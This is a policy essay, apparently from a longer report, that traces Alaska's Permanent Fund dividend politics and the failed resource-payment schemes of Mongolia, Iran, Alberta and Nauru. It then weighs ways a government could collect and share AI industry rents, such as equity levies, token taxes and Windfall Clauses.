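The court ruled that only a constitutional amendment could guarantee the dividend, so the dividend's supporters have proposed several. Wielechowski tried to bring one to the Senate floor, but senators voted 14 to 6 against letting it skip a committee, according to the Juneau Empire's *Senate votes down amendment to protect the PFD in the Constitution*.

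In 2021 Dunleavy proposed to spend half of the yearly draw on dividends. His administration estimated that the plan would need an extra $3 billion from the earnings reserve and $300 million in new revenue before the budget balanced, according to minutes from the Alaska Legislature (2021).

That December, amid the argument over larger withdrawals, the fund's trustees dismissed its chief executive, Angela Rodell, after a year of very high returns. The governor appoints the trustees, and the state constitution protects the fund's principal but not its managers. Rodell, who had defended the limit on withdrawals, called the dismissal political retribution. Investigators hired by the legislature found no evidence that Governor Dunleavy had ordered it.

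In April 2024, the Alaska House rejected a constitutional amendment to guarantee dividends under the formula in state law, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska House rejects constitutional amendment guaranteeing formula-based PFD* (2024). The amendment fell five votes short of the two-thirds it needed to go to the public. An opinion piece in the Peninsula Clarion argued that a guarantee would put the dividend ahead of everything else that later Alaskans might need.

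Dunleavy's next version, Alaska Legislature's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 23* (2026), was better designed. It would have merged the earnings reserve into the principal and capped the yearly withdrawal at 5 percent of the fund's average value. Half of whatever legislators withdrew would have gone to residents without an appropriation. Legislators could still have cut the dividend by withdrawing less, but public services would have lost the same amount. Under the present system, they can spend whatever they cut from the dividend on services.

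*Governor Dunleavy Introduces Fiscal Plan Legislation* (Alaska Governor's Office, 2026) estimated that the amendment would pay about $3,600 a year from 2028. Dividends would have taken half of a $3.8 billion draw, or $1.9 billion, about $1.2 billion more than legislators set aside for them in 2025. Dunleavy's plan included a seasonal sales tax to raise $730 million a year and higher oil taxes to raise $131 million, together enough to cover roughly 70 percent of the difference. He also wanted to limit growth in state spending to 1 percent a year.

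The amendment went to the Senate Finance Committee in January 2026, and the Alaska Legislature's *SJR 23* (2026) lists no action after that, so the November ballot had no dividend amendment.

### The 2026 session and election

Legislators began the 2026 session worried about "just keeping the (Permanent Fund) dividend alive", as the Senate's finance co-chair, Bert Stedman, put it afterwards. After the Iran war began on 28 February, the state raised its oil price forecast for the coming year from $62 a barrel to about $75. It expected well over $500 million in extra revenue in the four months before that year began, and more than $500 million during the year itself.

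The House finance committee had written a dividend of about $3,800 into the budget, using nearly $1.5 billion from savings. Three minority Republicans joined the majority to remove it. One of them, Jeremy Bynum, said the state could not afford a payment of that size and that its numbers had to match whether he liked them or not. The House settled on about $1,500, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). The Republican leader, DeLena Johnson, predicted the figure would only fall from there.

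Alaska's dividend survived in a final budget that included a $1,000 dividend and a $200 energy payment, and that all 19 minority Republicans in the House voted against (Sabbatini and Ruel, 2026, *34th Alaska Legislature ends regular session after passing dozens of bills*). The energy payment gave residents about $120 million directly, roughly a tenth of the expected windfall. Legislators also nearly doubled the budget for building projects and increased school funding.

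To settle the dispute, Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 to each eligible resident, Stone (2026) reported in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*. The state would first ask dividend applicants and go ahead only if a majority agreed, according to the Wrangell Sentinel's *Walker's $10K final PFD a plausible political proposal*. The payment equals ten years of dividends at the present rate of $1,000, but a permanent $1,000 a year is worth about $20,000 to somebody who can earn 5 percent elsewhere. Current recipients may protect the fund from politicians, but they could also choose to cash out at the expense of future residents, who would lose the most and have no vote.

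Walker was not among the four candidates in November. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, beat three Republicans with 50.8 percent of the vote, according to *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff* (Bickerton, 2026). As a legislator he had supported whatever dividend the budget could afford, and he told Heckart (2026) that he wanted to rewrite the formula as a percentage of the fund's market value. Dave Bronson, who won 13.6 percent, wanted to work back towards the old formula, which he said would cost $2.4 billion. National discontent over prices and the war helped Democrats everywhere, so the result is weak evidence of voters' views on the dividend, though it does show that a candidate can win without promising the full payment.

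### A regressive tax or prudent budgeting?

Opponents of the cuts call them a tax in disguise. The 2025 dividend was about $2,800 a person below the formula amount, or $11,200 for a family of four. That is nearly a fifth of a $60,000 income, but less than 4 percent of a $300,000 income. Federal income tax widens the difference because dividends are taxable, so a family in a high bracket loses less from a cut, after tax, than a family that owes little.

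Keithley, who has campaigned against the cuts, compares the dividend with the investment income of richer families. In 2024 the highest-earning fifth of American households received an average of about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and similar income, and the middle fifth about $1,300. Under the formula, a family of three would have received about $11,400 in 2025, more than the top fifth's average, but it received $3,000.

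Defenders of the cuts point to the budget. A $1,500 dividend costs about $1 billion, or 15 percent of the state's general-purpose funds, and the full formula payment costs about two and a half times as much. The House rejected the larger dividend in a budget that added $148 million for schools and $17 million for a heating programme for poorer households. At a Commonwealth North forum in 2026, four of five speakers argued that the dividend in its current form was incompatible with a functioning state government. The fifth thought that Alaska's politics would get worse without it.

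The critics are right that a dividend cut takes the same amount from a child in a poor village as from a surgeon in Anchorage, and nothing from tourists or workers who fly in from other states. Dunleavy's sales tax would at least have collected something from visitors. But a smaller dividend is not necessarily worse for poor families than weaker schools or less heating aid. The budget argument is a good reason to pay less than the formula calls for, since the formula was designed when oil covered the cost of government. But it does not justify raising the money from dividends alone when the state has no income tax.

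### The Sanders bill under Alaska's rules

The Sanders bill would start where Alaska ended up after 2016, with direct payments competing against other Treasury spending and no guaranteed minimum. If Congress set aside 18 percent of the draw for payments, as Alaska's legislators did in 2025, the payment would be about $185 a year instead of a little over $1,000. Americans would also have no history of receiving the cheque, and that history seems to have preserved Alaska's dividend.

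The ban on selling the fund's shares would also be weaker than Alaska's constitutional protection of principal, because it would be an ordinary federal law that a later Congress could repeal without a public vote. Amending the US constitution would require the approval of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states, so constitutional protection is out of reach for now.

Congress has an option that Alaska's legislators lacked, because the federal constitution has no general ban on dedicating revenue. Social Security pensions go out under a standing appropriation, with no yearly vote on the amount. The bill could do the same for a fixed share of the AI fund's payout, perhaps half, as in Dunleavy's amendment. A later Congress could still change the share, but it would have to pass a law, whereas Alaska's legislators can cut the dividend by writing a smaller number into the next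 budget.

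## What went wrong in other places that paid out resource money?

Alaska kept its fund and still pays a dividend, though a smaller one. Four other places did worse. Mongolia borrowed to pay its citizens. Iran fixed a monthly payment in rials and let inflation erode most of its value. Alberta stopped saving after about a decade, and Nauru lost most of what it had saved.

### Mongolia: election promises and borrowed money

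Mongolia, which exports copper and coal, had fewer than 3 million people when its political parties began competing to hand out more of the proceeds. The competition dates back at least to the 2004 election, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*. The Democratic Party promised 10,000 togrogs (about $8) a month for every child, and the People's Party promised 500,000 togrogs to newlyweds and to parents of newborns. The two parties ended up governing together, but the budget could not cover their promises. They settled on 3,000 togrogs a month per child, at first only for poor families with three or more children. By 2006 copper was booming, so parliament taxed the mines' windfall profits and extended the payment to every child.

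In Mongolia's 2008 election campaign, the Democrats offered every citizen 1 million togrogs, about $855. The prime minister, who led the People's Party, objected that the country could not afford it, but his party soon promised 1.5 million. Neither party explained where the money would come from. *Resources-to-Cash* (Yeung and Howes 2015) estimates the cost of the People's Party's promise at 65 percent of Mongolia's GDP.

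Copper prices crashed within months, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent Mongolia $187 million on condition that it drop untargeted payments. By late 2009 copper had recovered and the government had signed an agreement with foreign investors to develop Oyu Tolgoi, a huge copper and gold deposit. Parliament then set up the Human Development Fund, which was supposed to save mining income and also pay it out, with no limit on either. The fund paid each citizen 120,000 togrogs in 2010 and 21,000 a month (about $17) from January 2011 to June 2012.

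In 2011 the fund spent nearly 800 billion togrogs but collected about 300 billion from mining. The gap was about 4.5 percent of GDP, almost as large as the government's entire budget deficit that year. The fund filled it with loans and advance payments from mining companies, so Mongolians were receiving the future income of mines that had barely started producing. In 2012 it also took $310 million from Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, the state coal company, which left the company technically insolvent. To keep operating, the company had to borrow and sell future coal to a Chinese buyer at a steep discount.

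The payments were only part of the government's overspending. The IMF's *Public Information Notice* (2012) attributed inflation of around 15 percent mainly to government spending, which rose 62 percent in 2011. The fund accounted for roughly a quarter of that increase.

The money did help poor people while it lasted. Yeung and Howes estimate that 34 percent of Mongolians were poor in 2011 and that 47 percent would have been without the payments. The payments raised the amount the poorest tenth could spend by about 70 percent. The estimate assumes that people spent all the money and that the payments changed neither prices nor how much anyone worked, so it probably overstates the gain.

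In December 2011 Mongolia's parliament banned campaign promises of cash from mining, and the universal payments stopped in mid-2012. Payments for children resumed that October. The fund left debts of 1.071 trillion togrogs to its successor, which cleared them only in 2019. Yeung and Howes cite polls in which support for handing out mining money directly fell from about 20 percent around 2008 to about 10 percent in 2014, when state investment was roughly four times as popular.

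Politicians still found ways to promise money. The new ban that parliament wrote into the 2019 election law does not mention dividends. In May 2020, a month before an election, the government raised the monthly child payment fivefold to 100,000 togrogs, citing the pandemic. Since 2024, 34 percent of the dividends from state mining companies has gone into individual accounts that citizens can use for health, education and housing. Each account held 175,400 togrogs, or about $49, by mid-2025, according to *MNT 131 billion Allocated to Citizens' Individual Savings Accounts*, from Mongolia's Ministry of Labour and Social Protection. The target is 10 million togrogs each by 2030, according to Adiya's *Inside Mongolia's Sovereign Wealth Fund Overhaul*. The deposits planned for 2025 come to about 142,000 togrogs a person, and at that rate the accounts would take almost 70 years to reach the target.

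### Iran: a fixed sum and 40 percent inflation

For decades Iran distributed its oil wealth by selling fuel to its people almost free. Before December 2010 petrol cost about 10 US cents a litre and diesel less than 2. Officials estimated that these and other price subsidies cost over $100 billion a year and that 70 percent of the benefit went to 30 percent of the population, mostly better-off people who used more fuel.

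On 19 December 2010 Iran's government raised the prices of fuel, electricity, water and bread, in some cases many times over, and began paying 455,000 rials a month for each person, about $45 at the official exchange rate. The payments were worth 28 percent of income for a family of four with a median income, according to *Universal Basic Income by Default* (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019). The government had deposited the first payments in people's bank accounts weeks earlier, but nobody could withdraw them until the day prices rose. Salehi-Isfahani (2014), in *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment*, thinks these deposits helped convince people who did not trust the government that they would be compensated. Iran avoided the riots that often follow much smaller increases in fuel prices.

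The government paid everybody the same amount because its attempt to target the money had failed. It had sorted households into three income groups, but so many people complained about their group that it gave up.

The payment was too large from the start. The law capped the first year's revenue from higher prices at $20 billion and gave households up to half. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government wanted to move faster, so it waited until the last quarter of the Iranian year, then raised prices enough to collect much of the year's allowance in three months, and based the monthly payment on those months. By Karshenas and Tabatabai's calculation, the law implied a payment of about $17, a little over a third of what people received. Businesses were supposed to get 30 percent of the proceeds to help them save energy, but the household payments left almost nothing for them.

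The payments exceeded the new revenue by about a third, according to Salehi-Isfahani, and the government printed money to cover the difference. In his account, the resulting inflation turned the public against the reform, and parliament refused further price increases. Karshenas and Tabatabai are less sure that the payments caused inflation. They note that households got back roughly what they and others were paying in higher prices, and that inflation jumped for six months and then fell quickly. All three attribute much of the later damage to sanctions and the collapse of the rial. Inflation passed 40 percent in 2012–13.

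Whatever caused the inflation, the government kept the payment at 455,000 rials. By 2017 it had lost about 70 percent of its purchasing power, and by the end of 2018 it was worth less than $5 at the market exchange rate. The government had also fixed energy prices in rials, so inflation undid the reform that funded the transfers. Petrol that cost about 70 cents a litre after the 2010 increase sold for about 25 cents in early 2014.

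As in Alaska, politicians in Iran found it much harder to stop the payment than to let it shrink. Inflation reduced its real value for everybody without a vote. In April 2016 parliament passed a law that would have excluded about 24 million people, but the government removed only 5 million and had to restore 1.5 million of them after complaints. It planned to exclude millions more in 2018 but dropped the idea after unrest in about a hundred cities.

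Salehi-Isfahani found that the share of Iranians living on less than $5 a day, adjusted for local prices, fell from 10.2 percent in 2009 to 5.1 percent in 2012, while sanctions were hurting the economy. That fall is hard to explain without the transfers. But by 2015 inequality had begun to rise again as the payment lost its value. In October 2026, with the United States blockading Iran's ports, the government was preparing larger food coupons, according to Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026).

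Cheap fuel had been a way of sharing out oil wealth in kind, and the reform replaced part of it with cash. The payments can still be seen as a kind of oil dividend for that reason, although Karshenas and Tabatabai object, correctly as a matter of accounting, that the money came from higher prices at home rather than from oil exports.

### Alberta: a saving rule that nobody had to keep

Alberta, Canada's main oil province, created its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976, the year Alaskans voted for theirs. The province planned to save 30 percent of its revenue from oil, gas and other non-renewable resources. It cut the share to 15 percent in 1983 and ended regular deposits in 1987, when oil was cheap and the budget was in deficit. For decades governments also spent the fund's earnings. The fund has received less than 5 percent of resource revenue since it began, according to Unpublished's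 *Alberta's fund a cautionary tale for Carney's national sovereign wealth fund*.

In early 2006, when oil was expensive again, Premier Ralph Klein's government sent C$400 to nearly every Albertan. The payments, known as "Ralph bucks", cost about C$1.4 billion and came from a budget surplus, not from the fund. No formula or law provided for a second payment, and the province has never made one. The payments probably did nothing to protect the fund, since nobody expected more cheques.

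Alberta's fund held C$32.0 billion (roughly US$23 billion) on 31 March 2026, according to the Government of Alberta's *Heritage Savings Trust Fund*. That is a quarter of what Alaska has, in a province with almost seven times as many people, and it comes to less than US$5,000 per resident, compared with Alaska's US$124,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because Alaska has had far more oil revenue per person. Albertans also benefited from the money their government did not save, including through low taxes and no provincial sales tax. Still, Alaska's constitution required its government to keep making deposits in bad years, while Alberta's government could stop when it wanted to.

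Alberta now plans to build its fund to C$250 billion by 2050 and to withdraw money only after that. It has started reinvesting the fund's earnings, and it deposited C$2.8 billion of surplus cash in 2025. Without new deposits, the fund would reach about C$200 billion by 2050 if it repeated last year's 8.0 percent return every year, and about C$130 billion if it returned 6 percent a year. At 6 percent, the province would have to deposit about C$2.4 billion every year to reach its target, but the 30 percent rule lasted only seven years.

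### Nauru: savings without supervision

Nauru is a Pacific island of about 12,000 people, and for much of the twentieth century it exported unusually pure phosphate for fertiliser. When phosphate prices were high in the 1970s, its GDP per person was an estimated $50,000, according to RNZ (2025). The government put part of the income into the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust, which also held a fund for the owners of the mined land. The trust was supposed to support the island after the phosphate ran out.

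When phosphate prices began to fall around 1988, Nauru drew on the trust and its savings in the Bank of Nauru instead of cutting its spending to match. Poor management of the trust's investments made matters worse. Nauru owned what had once been the tallest building in Melbourne, and it backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed in 1993 after a short run. By a commonly cited estimate, the trust's value fell from about A$1.3 billion in 1991 to A$138 million in 2002. A group of landowners sued the trust in 2006.

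Mining had also stripped the interior of the island, so Nauruans had little else to live on. Dauvergne, in *A Dark History of the World's Smallest Island Nation*, blames greed, gross incompetence and colonial mismanagement. Britain, Australia and New Zealand controlled the mining until around independence in 1968 and paid Nauruans very little for the phosphate.

Nauru started again in November 2015 with an Intergenerational Trust Fund, which publishes annual reports and assesses itself against the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code for sovereign wealth funds. A self-assessment is weaker evidence than an outside audit, but it is more than the old trust's beneficiaries had. Much of the country's income now comes from Australia, which agreed in 2025 to pay nearly A$70 million a year for the upkeep of people it wants to deport to Nauru.

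Landowners in Nauru received royalties for their own land, and the country never paid an equal dividend, so its experience is useful mainly as evidence of what can happen to the savings.

### What the four cases share

| Place | Payments ahead of income | Amount fixed in money | Accounts | Rule for saving or paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | Yes, with loans and mining prepayments | Yes, for one or two years at a time | The fund's deficit was visible, but nobody had to act on it | Election promises set the payments |
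| Iran | Yes, partly with printed money | Yes, the same sum for years | A separate office ran the scheme at a loss | The law gave households up to half; the government took more for them |
| Alberta | No, but it spent the fund's earnings | One payment of C$400 | Public annual reports | The province dropped its 30 percent target |
| Nauru | Yes, by drawing down savings | No equal payment | Poor | Nobody kept spending in line with income |

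No column applies fully to all four places. Alberta, for example, kept decent accounts but still saved very little. The closest thing to a common cause, shown in the last column, is that each government could spend more, or save less, than the scheme's founders had intended, and nobody could stop it. Iran is a warning against relying on an ordinary law, since its government followed the wording of the 2010 statute while defeating its purpose.

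Setting the payment as a fixed sum of money is a separate mistake, which a government can easily avoid by indexing the payment to prices or defining it as a share of revenue. Iran could not easily have afforded full indexing under sanctions. A payment defined as a share of revenue would have fallen too, but people would have known why.

The AI proposals could lead to the same mistakes. Trump's $5,000 election promise resembles the competing cash promises in Mongolia's 2008 election. If a government owned shares in unprofitable AI companies while voters were waiting for a dividend, it would be tempted to borrow against future profits, as Mongolia borrowed against its mines.

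### Paying oil money straight to citizens

Some economists had hoped payments like these would cure bad government. In *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse*, Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian (2003) argued that oil and minerals slow growth mainly by damaging a country's institutions. They blamed Nigeria's poor record on waste and corruption, and proposed distributing its oil revenue directly to the public. They expected corruption in the payments too, but thought even a flawed scheme would be "vastly superior to the status quo".

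Moss developed the idea at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington (*Oil to Cash*, 2011), and later expanded it into a book with Lambert and Majerowicz (*Oil to Cash*, 2015). Under their plan, a government would pay every citizen an equal share of resource revenue and then tax some of it back. Paying someone $100 and taxing away $30 costs the treasury the same as paying $70. But the person sees the $30 tax, and Moss expected taxpayers to demand more from the state than people who pay no tax. Officials would also have less money to steal, and the poor would gain the most relative to their incomes.

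Critics accept that the poor would gain, but they doubt that cash transfers would change how a state behaves. Gupta, Segura-Ubiergo and Flores pointed out in a 2014 IMF paper that nobody had tested this. Gillies (2010) argued that direct payments would be hardest to run in the countries that needed them most, because the same weak institutions would have to run them. The OECD advises governments to set up a stabilisation fund, which saves in good years to cover bad ones, before they pay anyone.

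Moss and Majerowicz answered these and other doubts in *Oil-to-Cash Won't Work Here! Ten Common Objections* (2013), often by asking what the government would otherwise do with the money. This is a good reply to critics who compare cash transfers with well-built schools in a country where officials steal the school budget. It works less well for Mongolia, because it assumes that the payments replace other spending. Mongolia's government increased its other spending while making the payments, so officials did not have less money to misuse.

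The tax part of the plan is untested. Yeung and Howes note that neither Alaska nor Mongolia taxes its payments, and they doubt that taxing them could work in poor countries, where few people outside formal jobs pay income tax.

Some evidence suggests that payments make people more demanding. Mongolians protested whenever the money was late, and in April 2010 they forced the government to publish a payment timetable. Yeung and Howes count this as a small gain in accountability. But the protesters were defending their own payments, and there were no comparable protests while the fund was running up its debts.

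### How far four cases can support a general claim

These four cases were selected because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such schemes fail. A proper test would compare what happened to the money in every resource-rich country whose government considered direct payments, including those that never paid anyone. Even that test would have a small sample. In 2015, Yeung and Howes knew of only two schemes that explicitly paid citizens out of resource revenue, in Alaska and Mongolia.

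The causes are also hard to separate. Mongolia's plans depended on copper prices and on two mines that were running late. Iran faced sanctions that would have damaged any programme, and Nauru's finances might have collapsed under the same managers even without payments to landowners. Alberta's failure suggests that weak institutions are not the whole explanation, because the province is rich and well governed, but its failure was also the mildest.

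The cases are good evidence against some broad claims. Mongolia's experience refutes the idea that giving citizens a direct stake reliably makes politicians careful with the money. Iran's refutes the idea that a popular payment is safe once most of the country receives it. Some lessons are arithmetic and don't depend on the number of cases. At 40 percent inflation, a fixed cash payment loses almost half its purchasing power in two years, however it is funded.

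## Is there an AI rent to share, and who could collect it?

Alaska and Norway owned their oil before anyone pumped it, so a company that wanted to drill had to accept the state's terms. The American government does not own AI in this way. Private companies design the chips, build the data centres and train the models, and they could do much of this work abroad. DeHaven (2026) therefore argues in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund* that neither Alaska's fund nor Norway's is a precedent for taking half of a private company.

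DeHaven, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, is right about ownership. But governments also tax income from things they do not own, and they can tax rent heavily without driving producers away, whoever owns the asset. The oil comparison could therefore hold without government ownership, provided that AI companies earn rents and a government can identify those rents.

### Lasting rents and temporary shortages

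Oil earns rent because nobody can make more of a good deposit. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) separate such income from ordinary profit with a simple equation for what an economy produces:

Y = A × K^γ × F^(1−γ)

K is capital that companies can build more of, such as machines, and F is capital in fixed supply, such as land. A is productivity, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how income divides between K and F. If γ is 0.8, the owners of F receive a fifth of all income. A government can take most of that fifth without shrinking the economy, because the land is still there when its owners earn less. Taxing the normal return to K, however, makes people invest less. If officials cannot distinguish income from K and income from F and must tax both at one rate, a higher rate is justified than if there were only K, though it will reduce investment somewhat.

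Most of what AI runs on is reproducible capital (K), since factories can make more chips and builders can put up more data centres. Korinek and Lockwood, in *The future of tax policy* (2026), liken a tax on computing hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, but the argument is standard in public finance.) But they consider a tax on a chip company's monopoly profits, if it earns any, efficient.

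However, a high profit is not always a rent. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion to develop a model, nine fail, and the tenth earns $100 billion. The winner makes a $90 billion profit, but the ten together only break even. Economists call the winner's surplus a quasi-rent. If companies had expected a heavy tax on it, some of the ten, possibly including the winner, would never have started.

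### Who earns the money in 2026

The largest profits are in chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, more than half of its revenue, and its gross margin was 74.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Even if 25 percent of that profit was a fair return for investors and for years of risky research, the rent for those three months would be nearly $50 billion.

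It is harder to say how long this can last. Margins of 75 percent give every large customer a reason to design its own chips, as Google and Amazon already do. Some of the demand may also be weaker than it looks. Prospect magazine points to Nvidia's 2025 deal to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which was to spend the money on Nvidia's chips.

The companies that make the leading models earn far less. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without about $2 billion in costs from a programme that matches employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. Anthropic reports an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, but that excludes the cost of paying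 staff in shares, which the other shareholders bear.

Two things held down Anthropic's profit. It had to rent computing capacity at short notice, which cost much more than its long-term contracts, so some of the income from its models went to suppliers with spare chips. It also gave up about $600 million of revenue, compared with the quarter before, through lower prices and discounts. Where rivals force prices down, users receive the rent as cheaper AI, and the seller has none left for a government to collect.

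Investors expect this to change. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's likely market value at $1.8 to $2 trillion, nearly 30 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter pace. But Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, or about 13 years of revenue at that pace. If its models become very profitable, its suppliers already have a claim on much of the income.

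Land and grid access look more like oil. A site with a large power connection is valuable because the local grid can serve only a limited number of them, and the holder did not create that shortage. A state could auction new connections, much as Alaska auctioned its Prudhoe Bay leases in 1969. The rent would last until there were enough power stations and lines, which may take many years to build. It varies by location and is probably small compared with Nvidia's profits, since chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data centre's cost.

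Public training data is valuable, but it does not earn AI labs a rent, because they can all copy the same web pages and competition passes the benefit on to customers. A dataset that only one company holds can earn a rent, and Korinek and Lockwood list such datasets among the likely rents of an AI economy, along with land, radio spectrum and monopoly profits.

### Taking shares

AI rents are hard to capture with a tax on one activity because they may move from chip makers to model makers, or to companies that don't exist yet. Shares avoid this problem as long as the public owns the companies that end up with the profit. Korinek and Lockwood also see shares as insurance, since the public would receive little if AI disappointed and a great deal if it replaced most work.

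The Sanders bill would take half of each large AI company once. In theory, a surprise tax on existing wealth does not discourage investment, because the investment has already happened. But the bill also covers companies that grow past the threshold later. Their founders would know about the tax in advance, so for them it would work like a permanent 50 percent tax on the value of a successful company. Korinek and Lockwood regard one-time taxes on capital as impractical because investors fear that the government will tax them again.

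Companies would also look for ways round the threshold. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports that the definition of AI services depends on how much computing power went into training a model, and that the commerce secretary would adjust the cut-off every year. Companies would have only 90 days to split off their AI businesses, which could not then share directors with the rest of the company or lend to it. The penalty for not handing over the shares is $1 million on top of the shares owed, a trivial sum for companies of this size. The levy also has a constitutional problem, because the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without fair payment. Ilya Somin, a law professor cited in Huddleston and DeHaven's *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026), calls the levy an obvious confiscation.

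Even a successful levy might bring in little cash. Nvidia's net income and earnings per share imply about 24 billion shares, and it pays a quarterly dividend of 25 cents a share. A fund with half of the shares would collect about $12 billion a year, or $36 for each of 340 million Americans. Half of Nvidia's profit at the current pace would be about $380 each. Nvidia returns most of its spare money by buying back its own shares, and a fund that cannot sell its shares receives no cash from buybacks.

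Donated shares avoid the legal fight and do not frighten investors, since companies choose whether to give, but they are also much smaller. If every company in the Sanders plan gave 5 percent, a fund paying out 5 percent a year could send each American about $100 a year. OpenAI's 5 percent alone would provide about $6 each.

### Charging for electricity, tokens or data

A charge on use brings in cash from the start, whether or not the company makes a profit. This is convenient for a government that wants to pay a dividend, but it means the charge falls on normal returns as well as rents.

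Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax on data centres' energy use. Electricity is already metered, so a company could escape the tax only by moving its computing abroad or generating unmetered power. If American data centres used 300 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $3 billion, about $9 a person. Power is a modest part of the cost of AI, so a higher rate might not prevent much construction, although it would favour sites in other countries. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that governments should match each tax to a specific aim. An energy tax that reduced electricity use would also reduce the dividend it funded.

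Token taxes have attracted more attention. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a fixed federal charge on each token, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarises the writer Dave Friedman's objections. A token is an accounting unit, and AI companies write the software that splits text into tokens, so they could report fewer of them for the same work. Friedman also estimates that token prices fall about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge that is tiny this year could exceed the price of the service next year. A tax on American providers would also make foreign ones more attractive.

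A tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill avoids most of these problems. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose one that governments would collect where people use the AI, through the cloud companies that run the models. Those companies would check the reported number of tokens from outside the model, apply an average rate if the check failed, and inspect the model's inner workings as a last resort. These checks matter less under a percentage tax than Irwin and colleagues suggest, because the tax office mainly needs to know how much the customer was billed.

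Collecting at the place of use matters most for countries without a leading AI company. Irwin and colleagues note that multinationals can move the ownership of software to low-tax countries, which leaves little profit to tax where the customers are. In Wossnig's simulation of a country like Britain, corporate taxes, robot taxes and token taxes largely miss the rent, which leaves the country as a licence fee. A tax on AI revenue earned inside the country, or on the fee as it crosses the border, reaches it. A token tax may still work if it is charged as a percentage of local customers' bills, because that is close to the revenue tax in his model. The simulation assumes that the rent is about an eighth of output, so it shows which taxes could reach a large rent but is not evidence that one exists.

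Korinek and Lockwood, like Irwin and colleagues, would exempt business customers, because a tax on business use raises the cost of everything made with AI. That exemption would remove most of the money the tax could raise. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered tokens, and customers who each spend at least $100,000 a year supply 74 percent of the total, according to the research firm Sacra.

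The arithmetic for a revenue levy is short. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of about $100 billion a year in July 2026, according to Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*. Amodei has suggested a levy of 3 percent on revenue from model use:

$100 billion × 0.03 ÷ 340 million people = about $9 a person a year

The 10 percent surcharge that Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed would raise about $29 per person. Exempting large customers would reduce the payment from the 3 percent levy to a little over $2 if OpenAI's customers resembled Anthropic's, though OpenAI sells more to consumers. If the two companies' revenue grew tenfold, to $1 trillion, the 3 percent levy without the exemption would pay $88. Matching Alaska's $1,000 would then require 34 percent of revenue, more than twice Anthropic's adjusted operating margin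 of 15 percent.

A 20 percent tax on Nvidia's profit at the current pace would raise about $150 a person, assuming the company did not change its behavior in response. So a charge on the part of the industry that earns the rent could raise many times more than a charge on tokens, even though tokens are the more visible product. But the revenue could drop quickly if Nvidia's margins fell.

Data licensing fees would charge AI companies for the data they train on. In *The AI Dividend*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed that large companies pay $0.001 for each word their models generate, in return for a licence to train on public data. The Commerce Department would divide the money equally among residents, and Schneier and Raghavan expected each to get a couple of hundred dollars. Paying everyone $200 would take $68 billion, or fees on 68 trillion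 words a year. But a reader of the essay pointed out that the fee was hundreds of times the price of OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, so people would have generated far fewer words and the fund would have received much less.

### Promising to share later

Under a Windfall Clause, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extreme. Signing costs almost nothing while such profits are unlikely, and it does not discourage investment, since the company sets its own terms. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a clause that began at 1 percent of that would apply only to annual profits above $1.2 trillion. Nvidia's profits are running at about a fifth of that rate.

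The difficulty would be getting the company to pay when the money fell due. Alaska's legislators abandoned a dividend formula written into state law, and a company this rich would have more lawyers and be less accountable to voters. A binding contract would help, but someone would need the legal standing and the money to enforce it.

| Method | What the charge falls on | How companies could avoid it | Effect on investment | Rough yearly sum per American |
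|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity levy of 50 percent | Shares in large AI companies | Stay under the threshold, move abroad, sue | Large for companies still growing | $1,000 if the fund could pay out 5 percent |
| Donated shares of 5 percent | Whatever companies offer | Decline to give | Small | $6 from OpenAI alone, $100 from all |
| Electricity charge of 1 cent | Data-centre power | Build abroad | Small at low rates | $9 |
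| Revenue or token levy of 3 percent | Customers' bills | Use foreign or self-run models | Moderate if business pays, small if exempt | $9, or about $2 with the exemption |
| Windfall Clause | Extreme future profits | Break or renegotiate the promise | Very small | Nothing at present profits |
| Data fee of $0.001 a word | Words generated | Shorter answers, foreign models | Severe at this rate | About $200 on its proposers' estimate |

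### The government as owner and regulator

Only government-owned shares in AI companies could plausibly pay a dividend the size of Alaska's soon, but they create a conflict of interest that taxes mostly avoid. The government already regulates AI companies, buys from them, investigates them and can prosecute them. DeHaven compares a government that also owns shares in them to a referee in a basketball final who has bet on one of the teams.

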